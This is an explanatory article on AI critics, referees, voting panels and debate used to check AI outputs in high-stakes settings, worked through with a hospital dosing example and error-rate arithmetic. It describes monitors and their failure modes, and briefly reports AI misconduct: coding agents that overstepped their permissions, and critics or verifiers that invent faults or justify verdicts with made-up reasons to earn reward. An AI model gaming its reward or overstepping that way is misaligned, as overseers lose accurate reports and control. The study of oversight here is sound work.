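# Critics, referees and multi-agent debate for checking AI outputs in high-stakes decisions

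## What are critics, referees and debating agents?

Critics, referees and debating agents are AI systems that check the work of another AI system before anyone relies on it. The system under review, called the working agent, may give an answer, such as a diagnosis, or propose an action, such as a payment. Any agent that examines this output is a reviewer. A critic is a reviewer that looks for and reports faults, without necessarily ruling on the output. A referee is a reviewer that gives a verdict to approve the output, block it, or escalate it, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger reviewer. A panel is a group of reviewers whose separate verdicts are combined by a rule such as majority vote. In a debate, agents read and answer one another's arguments before a decision.

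Other sources use these terms more loosely. Research papers mostly call a referee a "judge". Google's Chrome browser has a "User Alignment Critic". Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a separate model that approves or vetoes each action the browsing agent proposes. That makes it a referee, although it also sends back feedback after a veto, as a critic would.

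### One dose, four arrangements

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant reads patient records and proposes medication doses. Of 1,000 proposed doses, 20 would harm the patient. One of the 20 is a week of an antibiotic at the standard adult dose for a patient whose latest blood test shows failing kidneys. The kidneys clear this drug, so repeated standard doses would build up to a toxic level.

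A single critic is given the order and the record and told to find faults. If it works, it writes that the dose ignores the kidney result and cites the test. Unless the critic can block the order itself, the assistant then has to revise the order, or a pharmacist has to read the objection and cancel it.

On a panel, three reviewers receive the same material and vote without seeing each other's verdicts. Two vote to block and one votes to approve, so the majority rule blocks the order. A hospital could instead block an order whenever any reviewer objects, which would stop more harmful doses but also delay more doses that are safe. If all three reviewers consult the same standard dosing table and skip the blood test, they make the same error and approve the order unanimously, and neither rule blocks it.

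In a debate, one agent might defend the dose while another attacks it. The attacker cites the kidney result. The defender replies that a first dose needs no reduction, which can be true of such drugs. The attacker answers that the order runs for seven days. The agents now disagree only about how many doses the order covers, which anyone can look up. They may settle on an answer themselves, or a referee may read the exchange and decide.

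A referee can also work without a debate, using either the order and the record alone or a critic's objections. In this case, the referee should block the order. If the record held two conflicting blood tests, the referee should escalate the order to the pharmacist. Hospitals could combine these arrangements. For example, a critic could write objections to every order, while a panel rules only on orders for the most dangerous drugs.

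### Answers, actions and the moment of the check

An action that can't be undone needs to be checked beforehand. When an assistant answers a doctor's question about the right dose, the doctor can still catch a mistake, but if the assistant releases the order to an infusion pump, nobody can take the drug back out of the patient.

Software companies already sort actions this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a referee for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. File edits inside the user's project skip the referee, because version control lets the user review them later. Most commands that affect anything outside the project go to the referee before they run, and its default rules block actions that cause irreversible losses, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. According to Parker, Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user's permission before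 it completes a purchase or sends a message.

A pilot in Utah shows human review moving from before an AI's output is released to afterwards. The company Doctronic runs an AI system there that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions and controlled drugs, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. Accounts of the next phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check on a 10% sample of cases, whereas Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company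 expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt.

Checking afterwards mostly protects later patients. The hospital may learn that its assistant overlooks kidney results and fix the assistant, but the first patients have already had the drug. Checking only a sample can also miss the problem. If the hospital reviewed a random 100 of its 1,000 doses, it would find two of the 20 harmful ones on average, and about one time in eight it would find none.

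### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty before any review. In the hospital it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of harmful doses and falsely flags 5% of sound ones:

| | Harmful doses | Sound doses | Total |
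|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Passed | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The review cuts the harmful share from 2% of all doses to about 0.4% of those that pass. Yet only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about one in four. A pharmacist who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong three times out of four, even though the reviewer judges 95% of sound doses correctly. Sound doses outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a good detection rate on the small one. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

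*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Real base rates may well be lower than 2%. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. At 2.98 per 1,000, only about one in 22 of the flags raised by the reviewer in the table would be correct.

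Lowering the false-alarm rate does more to raise the share of flags that are right than lowering the miss rate does. Anthropic tested its referee on 10,000 ordinary actions by coding agents its staff used and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The full system falsely flagged 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. A hospital reviewer with those rates would flag about 17 harmful doses and four sound ones, so about four flags in five would be right. However, coding slips are a poor guide to dosing errors, and 52 cases is a small sample.

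The same system also shows a trade-off between the two error rates. It runs a fast filter, then a slower check on whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In the hospital, it would let through about one harmful dose and raise 83 false alarms. Which rate a hospital should try harder to lower depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

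All of these rates depend on someone knowing which outputs were faulty, and in medicine that someone is usually another fallible reviewer. The same arithmetic applies to the Utah system, which sorts patients' requests into renewals to grant and renewals to withhold. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They called 31% of its refusals overly cautious. If that 31% holds for all refusals, and every renewal that the first doctor would not sign counts as unsuitable, the system let through about 25% of unsuitable requests. But a second doctor often overruled the first, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. If only the remaining 3% count as unsuitable, the same system's miss rate drops to about 10%.

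### Where the arrangements come from

People checked one another's work in these ways long before AI agents did. Scholarly journals ask outside experts to find fault with a manuscript and leave the decision to an editor. Journals call these experts referees, though their role is closer to the critic's. Hospitals use two-person sign-off, which *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as two nurses verifying key patient and medication details before a drug is given.

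Double-checking has a weaker record than its popularity suggests, probably because the second check is often not independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the observed doses, but only 36 of these (1.0%) got an independent one. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could sway the second. The required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). With so few independent checks, the study can't show whether independent checking works, but it suggests that a second check adds little when the second person starts from the first person's conclusion. Anthropic guards against the same problem by removing the working agent's messages from what its referee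 reads, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict.

Human reviewers miss many errors. In the simulation exercise *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 45% of participants failed to notice a documented allergy. The imaginary reviewer in the table has a miss rate of 20%, which is good by that standard.

Debate between AI agents has two separate origins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the judge only has to understand the point on which the agents end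 up disagreeing, not the whole subject. For example, a judge who couldn't work out the right antibiotic dose could still check whether a blood test is in the record.

The supporting theorem is about an idealised version of the game. A judge limited to quick computation can check a single proposed answer to any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. If both sides in a debate play perfectly, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go games of limited length. Experiments are needed to show whether human judges and trained agents come anywhere near this ideal, and the only formal one in the 2018 paper used a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. Agents trained this way could later answer without debating, so a hospital that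 ran a debate over every live order would be going beyond the original proposal.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, aimed instead to improve the models' answers, and their procedure has no judge. Several copies of a language model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and updates its own, and this exchange repeats. Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. In the hospital, three copies of the assistant would each work out the antibiotic dose, compare results and revise, with none assigned to attack the others' answers or choose between them. Du and colleagues reported higher accuracy than with a single agent, but they also saw agents converge on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it.

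Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate meant to produce better answers from debate meant to help a judge. The evidence for each should also be kept separate. If three copies of a model do better at arithmetic after discussing their answers, that is no reason to think a referee can spot a dishonest expert. Likewise, a referee's success does not show that discussion beats asking one model several times and taking a vote. In the studies Qian surveys, debate for better answers does not reliably beat this repeated sampling, while debate before a judge helped most clearly when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not.

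Success at either of the other tasks does not guarantee success at reviewing a finished output. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested both styles of debate on finding errors in answers that a model had already written. Compared with a single reviewer, both styles usually produced more trustworthy flags but caught fewer of the errors. For the hospital, that would mean fewer wasted calls to the pharmacist but more than four harmful doses reaching patients. Chen and colleagues attributed the competitive style's failures to debaters that misread the task or overstated their case to win. They found that a strong agent in the cooperative style could go wrong by trusting a weaker partner.

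## When does a critic find real errors?

A critic improves an answer only if it notices a fault that the working agent missed and the agent then fixes it without introducing another. But the critic may overlook the fault or report one that isn't there, and an agent that trusts a false report may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Draft, critique, revision, recheck

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research up to May 2024 and describes three stages: a first answer, feedback on it, and a refined answer. Many systems then check the refined answer. In the hospital, after the critic objects that the antibiotic order ignores the kidney result, the assistant might keep the first dose and reduce the rest. The critic then reads the new order, since the revision may have left the fault in place or created another, such as later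 doses too weak to treat the infection. The loop stops when the critic has no objections left or after a fixed number of rounds. If the critic still objects after the last round, the order should go to the pharmacist.

A loop can lower accuracy even if it catches most errors. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the loop repairs, and *d* the share of right drafts that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

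(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

Even if the loop corrected all 20 of the hospital's harmful doses, it would leave more harmful doses than it started with if it made more than 20 of the 980 safe ones (about 2%) harmful.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models lost accuracy when they reviewed their own answers without outside help. On 200 primary-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of reviewing its answer and answering again, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The wrong options in that test looked plausible, and the request for a review seems to have nudged the model towards one of them.

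Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, and a hospital wouldn't have those answers. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% because the procedure never changed an answer that was already right. Other gains came from weak first prompts. In an earlier study's writing task, the review step included instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

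GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may well fix more errors and introduce fewer. But when most drafts are right, any loop still has to keep *d*, the rate at which it makes correct drafts wrong, very small.

### Why might a critic see what the working agent missed?

There are four possible reasons why a model could correct a mistake that it didn't avoid in the first place. Finding a fault may be easier than avoiding it. The critic may also read the answer in a fresh context, know things that the working agent doesn't, or have tools.

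Logic puzzles show most clearly how checking an answer can be easier than producing it. In one used by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but a critic only has to point to one clause that fails. Similarly, an assistant choosing a drug dose has to weigh the infection and the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function, while a critic needs only one test result that rules the dose out. Approving the dose is harder than objecting to it, because to be sure it has no fault, the critic has to go through everything the assistant should have considered.

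In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, some people wrote summaries of short texts and hid a flaw in each, while others looked for faults. Reviewers who saw eight critiques written by a model found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, still less than half, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. The people who had planted the flaws judged the assisted critiques valid about as often as the unassisted ones (71% compared with 73%).

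The same study found that a critic may fail to report a fault it can detect. On the summaries, a model's yes-or-no ratings of whether answers were flawed identified bad answers better than its written critiques did, and this gap remained in larger models. Part of the gap may not come from unreported faults, because a model can rate an answer as flawed when the style suggests a careless writer, without locating any flaw. But a hospital could reasonably ask its critic for a score as well as objections, and recheck orders that score badly but draw no objection.

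A fresh context helps because models tend to carry on from what they have already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply. The "blind spot" is then

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

On average, 14 open models with no special training in long reasoning corrected errors presented as their own only about a third as often as identical errors presented as the user's, a blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The open models had the knowledge they needed, because adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut their blind spot by 89.3%.

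Tests with planted errors probably overstate how much a fresh context helps. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, in which case a fresh context would not help.

The blind spot may also be shrinking. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that mark a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However", whereas two large datasets written by reasoning models contain medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. But the blind spot remained in late 2025, when *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

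A critic with different knowledge could catch errors that another copy of the same model would repeat. Chen and colleagues calculated how many mistakes two models could avoid in judging GPT-4's answers if a referee always sided with whichever model was right. Pairing GPT-4 with Llama 2, a model from another company, could remove more than 30% of the mistakes, while pairing Llama 2 with its successor, Llama 3.1, could remove almost none. These figures are upper limits, since no real referee always picks the right side.

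Gains depend on how strong the critic is. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026) had one agent plan how to check a claim against a table, another carry out the plan, and a verifier approve the result or send it back. With a small Mistral model in all three roles, the system scored 0.23 out of 1 on scientific claims. Using a larger GPT model as the verifier raised the score to 0.58. But the Mistral model scored 0.49 when reasoning step by step on its own, so most of the improvement only made up for what the three-role arrangement had lost. A critic that is different but not stronger can also lead a better model to abandon a right answer. When the same verifier checked a Qwen model more than ten times its size, the score stayed at 0.71 on that test and fell from 0.76 to 0.73 on another.

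### What early critics missed

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested how often 12 models caught real errors in answers written by models. Experts labeled 900 answers as right or wrong, and the 12 models tried to do the same. On answers written by GPT-4, two versions of GPT-4 caught between 7% and 60% of the errors, depending on the task, while human experts caught 82% to 96%.

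When the GPT-4 versions flagged an answer, they were right at least 80% of the time. But about 62% of the answers in the test contained errors, so random flags would also have been right more often than not. On the task of writing maths problems, the newer version caught about 60% of errors and 89% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged around 12% of correct answers. At the hospital's base rate of 2%, only about one in 11 flags from a critic with those error rates would be right.

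A correct verdict could also come with a wrong explanation, especially from the open models. This might not matter for a referee that only blocks or approves, but it matters a great deal for a critic, because the working agent revises its answer based on the explanation. If the critic objects to the harmful antibiotic order by citing an allergy the patient doesn't have, the assistant may switch to another drug that the kidneys also clear, again at the standard dose.

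### How a critic learns to invent faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Because the bugs were planted, the contractors knew of at least one real fault in the code and could see which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

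CriticGPT caught more bugs planted in code than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did.

A critic's reward affects which faults it reports. Suppose it earns 1 point for each fault that the grader accepts and loses *c* points for each one that the grader rejects. If a suspected fault has probability *p* of being real, reporting it raises the critic's expected score when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, the critic gains by reporting everything. With a penalty of 1, it gains by reporting anything more likely real than not, and with a penalty of 4, only faults that are more than 80% likely to be real. But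 a false report loses points only if the grader recognises it as false, and McAleese and colleagues point out that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. An invented fault that sounds technical enough can therefore earn as much as a real one.

The reward for CriticGPT did count against invented faults, since contractors were told to favour accurate and concise critiques. It still faced a trade-off, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers turned this into a setting. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

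reward score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

Raising *k* produced critiques that caught more real errors but also invented more. The researchers could not say which value was best, because that depends on how people use the critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with caught about as many errors as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones.

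One such critic read training answers, mostly not code, that a first human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person checked the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar extent. The critic therefore pointed people towards answers worth a second look, although roughly three in four of its reports didn't lead to a serious downgrade, and some reviewers may have been swayed by reading the complaint first.

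### Checking the critic's reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek met the same problem in mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was

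1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|.

This reward does not depend on the faults the verifier lists. The verifier can correctly score a proof 0, justify the score with a made-up fault, and still receive the full reward.

To close this gap, the researchers used expert-rated reports to train a meta-verifier, which rates whether the faults in a verifier's report exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so that a correct score with invented reasons would earn little. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier, some of the gain may reflect what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better reports.

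The model that writes the proofs also learned to assess them. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to an honest and well-founded self-assessment. If the format and stated reasons are good, this works out as follows:

| The proof is | The model rates it as | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
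| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0.00 |

A model that can't find a correct proof does better to report that than to present a flawed proof as correct. It does better still if it can repair the flaw.

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 candidate proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews in total, before the first revision. It then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own attempts.

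These results are good evidence that a trained critic can find real errors without outside tools, which the prompted models of 2023 mostly could not do. It is less clear how well the results apply to medicine, because checking a dose requires a patient record that may be incomplete, whereas a competition proof contains everything needed to check it. Most hospitals would also be unwilling to pay for thousands of reviews per prescription.

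The verifier's later training also had a weakness. In the last two rounds, its own repeated reviews replaced human labels. If enough reviews reported a fault and the meta-verifier confirmed it, the proof got the lower score. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every review missed a fault, the flawed proof would enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier would be trained to accept it.

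### Tests, documents, compilers and proof checkers

Outside checks avoid this circle because their results don't come from a model's opinion. In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks just by being asked for feedback on them. Models did correct their answers when they had reliable outside feedback, or after large-scale training. One system in the survey, CRITIC, corrected answers using a code interpreter and web search, but failed to improve them without these tools.

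If the hospital's critic can look up the kidney result and the assistant can't, the critic will catch errors, but the hospital could get the same benefit by showing the result to the assistant before it drafts the order. For this reason, Kamoi and colleagues call it unfair to compare a system whose critic has extra information with an assistant that lacks it. A software test, by contrast, can't be run until the code exists, so its result is information that the first draft could not have used. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

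A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can execute, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. A proof checker examines every step of a proof written in a formal language. Convincing text around an error doesn't affect the result of either check. But a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question, and a compiler doesn't check whether a valid program does the right thing. Similarly, an order for seven days of an antibiotic at the standard dose has a real drug, a number and a unit, so it would pass any check of form even if it were wrong for the patient.

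*PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit in a medical setting. The system turns flowcharts for suspected cancer, which British doctors read by eye, into code that can recommend a patient's next step. One model reads the boxes and arrows from the page, and an ordinary program lists every route through them. Another model checks whether each box could become an exact rule without added assumptions. A model then writes the code, and a compiler checks it in place of a model critic. If the compiler rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to three times.

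The researchers ran three combinations of models on five flowcharts. All 15 resulting programs compiled in at most two rounds with the compiler, but only 6% to 49% of the boxes passed the audit, depending on the models. Boxes that failed became placeholders that always read "false", which a compiler accepts as valid. Most of the problems were in the flowcharts themselves. For example, "High risk of lung cancer" gives no threshold that a program could apply.

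The compiler therefore replaced the model critic only for questions of form. A model still judged what the boxes meant, and the results varied widely between models. On the bowel cancer flowchart, Claude Sonnet passed 50 of the 73 boxes and Gemini passed one. The program that lists the routes also depends on a model, because it can only follow arrows that the first model has read correctly. Abioye and colleagues give 234 routes for lung cancer in one table and 454 in another, without explaining the difference.

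The system flagged these gaps for human review. In a test on 25 invented patient records, it recommended the expected step for 18 and listed the criteria that a clinician had to settle for the other seven. Without such flags, the placeholders would be dangerous. A route applies only if all its conditions hold, so a placeholder that always reads "false" rules out every route that depends on it, and a patient who belonged on one of those routes could be sent elsewhere.

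### Can models tell which rules a program can check?

A system that uses both programs and model reviewers has to send each rule to one or the other. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can do this sorting. A program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement. If a rule that needs judgement goes to a program, the program will certify something that nobody has assessed, and the case will never reach a person. Sending a rule to a model when a program could check it only wastes a model call.

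Four models from three companies sorted 832 conditions from six sources by whether a program could check them. They agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut cases, but far less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, an American financial regulator. GPT-4o classed 41 of those 231 as checkable, and Llama 3.1 classed 145. Rhodes then kept only the conditions that all four models classed as checkable. On the regulatory text, 97.0% of these were checkable, according to labels that a model had assigned, but this method found only about a fifth of the checkable conditions.

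On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, the panel's precision fell to 83%, because seven of the 41 rules it unanimously called checkable were not. On the regulatory text, the models had different biases, so when one was wrong, another usually disagreed. On the agent's rules, they were all biased towards "checkable" and made the same errors. These rules often look mechanical. For example, one forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm that the agent reported having consent.

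The 83% comes from one agent's rules and depends on how Rhodes counted. Of the 24 rules that he treated as needing judgement, 20 were labelled as needing both a program and a judge. If these counted as checkable, at most four of the panel's 41 choices could be wrong, and its precision would be at least 90%. His stricter count seems right for safety, because a program that checks only part of such a rule leaves the rest unchecked. Most of the models were also old, but a newer reasoning model that he added did worse. It classed as checkable 92% of the agent rules that needed judgement.

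Rhodes tried to catch the panel's mistakes by having a model write a check for each rule and then testing it. The check had to rely on records the agent can't alter, respond when those records changed, and give the same result when someone reworded them. These tests rejected five of the panel's seven mistakes, but they also cut the number of rules correctly assigned to a program from 34 to 17, and precision rose only to 85%. For now, a hospital would do better to have pharmacists and programmers sort its prescribing rules by hand before the system goes live.

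## What does agreement among reviewers prove?

Agreement among reviewers is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. For example, all four of Rhodes's models sometimes made the same mistake about which rules a program could check. Reviewers who share errors like this can all agree and still be little more reliable than one of them alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two verdicts, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Adding voters then raises the majority's accuracy toward 100% if *p* is above one half, and lowers it toward zero if *p* is below one half.

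A reviewer's accuracy differs between harmful and safe doses, so the theorem applies to each group separately. The hospital's imaginary reviewer misses 20% of harmful doses and falsely flags 5% of safe ones. If reviewers like this made their errors independently, a majority of three would miss 10.4% of harmful doses and a majority of nine would miss 2.0%.

A reviewer can be accurate overall and still fail the better-than-chance condition on harmful doses. A reviewer that misses 60% of harmful doses and falsely flags 5% of safe ones correctly judges 94% of all doses, because so few are harmful. But a majority vote of three such reviewers would miss 65% of the harmful doses, more than one reviewer alone. Some of the early GPT-4 critics were at least this weak.

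### How many objections should block an order?

The hospital doesn't have to use a majority. With three independent reviewers, it could block an order after one objection, two or three:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful doses passed (of 20) | Safe doses flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Three reviewers, block on any objection | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.2 | 140 |
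| Three reviewers, block on a majority | 10.4% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 7 |
| Three reviewers, block only if all object | 48.8% | about 0.01% | 9.8 | 0.1 |

If one objection is enough to block an order, a harmful dose gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. But a safe dose passes only if all three approve it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Under the majority rule, a harmful dose gets through if at least two reviewers miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Requiring all three to object almost eliminates false alarms but lets through nearly half of the harmful doses.

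Only the majority rule lowers both error rates, but it isn't necessarily the best choice. A hospital might accept 140 false alarms to stop two more harmful doses.

### A blind spot that all three share

Now suppose that 10% of harmful doses are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because they all rely on a dosing table that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Each reviewer still misses 20% of harmful doses overall, so it misses one in nine of those that it could have caught. If these other misses are independent, blocking on any objection now misses

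0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

of harmful doses, more than 12 times the earlier figure. A hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss 10%.

The blind spot also makes unanimous approval less reassuring. If the reviewers were fully independent, about one in 5,300 orders approved by all three would be harmful. With the blind spot, about one in 420 would be, assuming that false alarms remain independent. Approval by one reviewer alone lowers the figure to about one in 230, so the two extra reviewers cut the remaining risk by less than half.

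### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

The effective number of reviewers is how many fully independent reviewers would give the same amount of information as a correlated panel. Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v* be the variance of one reviewer's score. The average score of *n* independent reviewers has variance *v*/*n*. If *k* reviewers have a correlation of *r* between each pair's scores, their average has variance

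*v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.2, nine reviewers are equivalent to 9/2.6, or about 3.5, independent ones, and with *r* = 0.39, to 9/4.12, or about 2.2. Adding reviewers can never raise the equivalent number above 1/*r*, which is 5 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second.

This number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, so a hospital can't use it to work out how often the whole panel will fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more models, even the correlations between every pair don't determine how often all of them are wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 18 of 90 harmful doses and every pair jointly misses 10. The correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 1.6, but all three together could miss as few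 as two of the doses or as many as 10. To find the actual figure, the hospital has to count the doses that every reviewer missed.

### How often do reviewers err together?

Engineers faced this question long before language models. Some safety-critical systems ran two or more separately written programs and compared their outputs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. This only works if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

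In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more tests. Six never failed, and the others were each right more than 99% of the time.

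Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said that running several versions could still be worthwhile even if it improved reliability less than the theory predicted.

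Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

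Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, models with nothing in common may still choose it. If the models agree on a harmful dose, a hospital that relies on the panel will miss the error, whatever caused the agreement.

An approve-or-block verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the value of agreement depends on whether reviewers err on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge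 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge dissented. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may only be a less common reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

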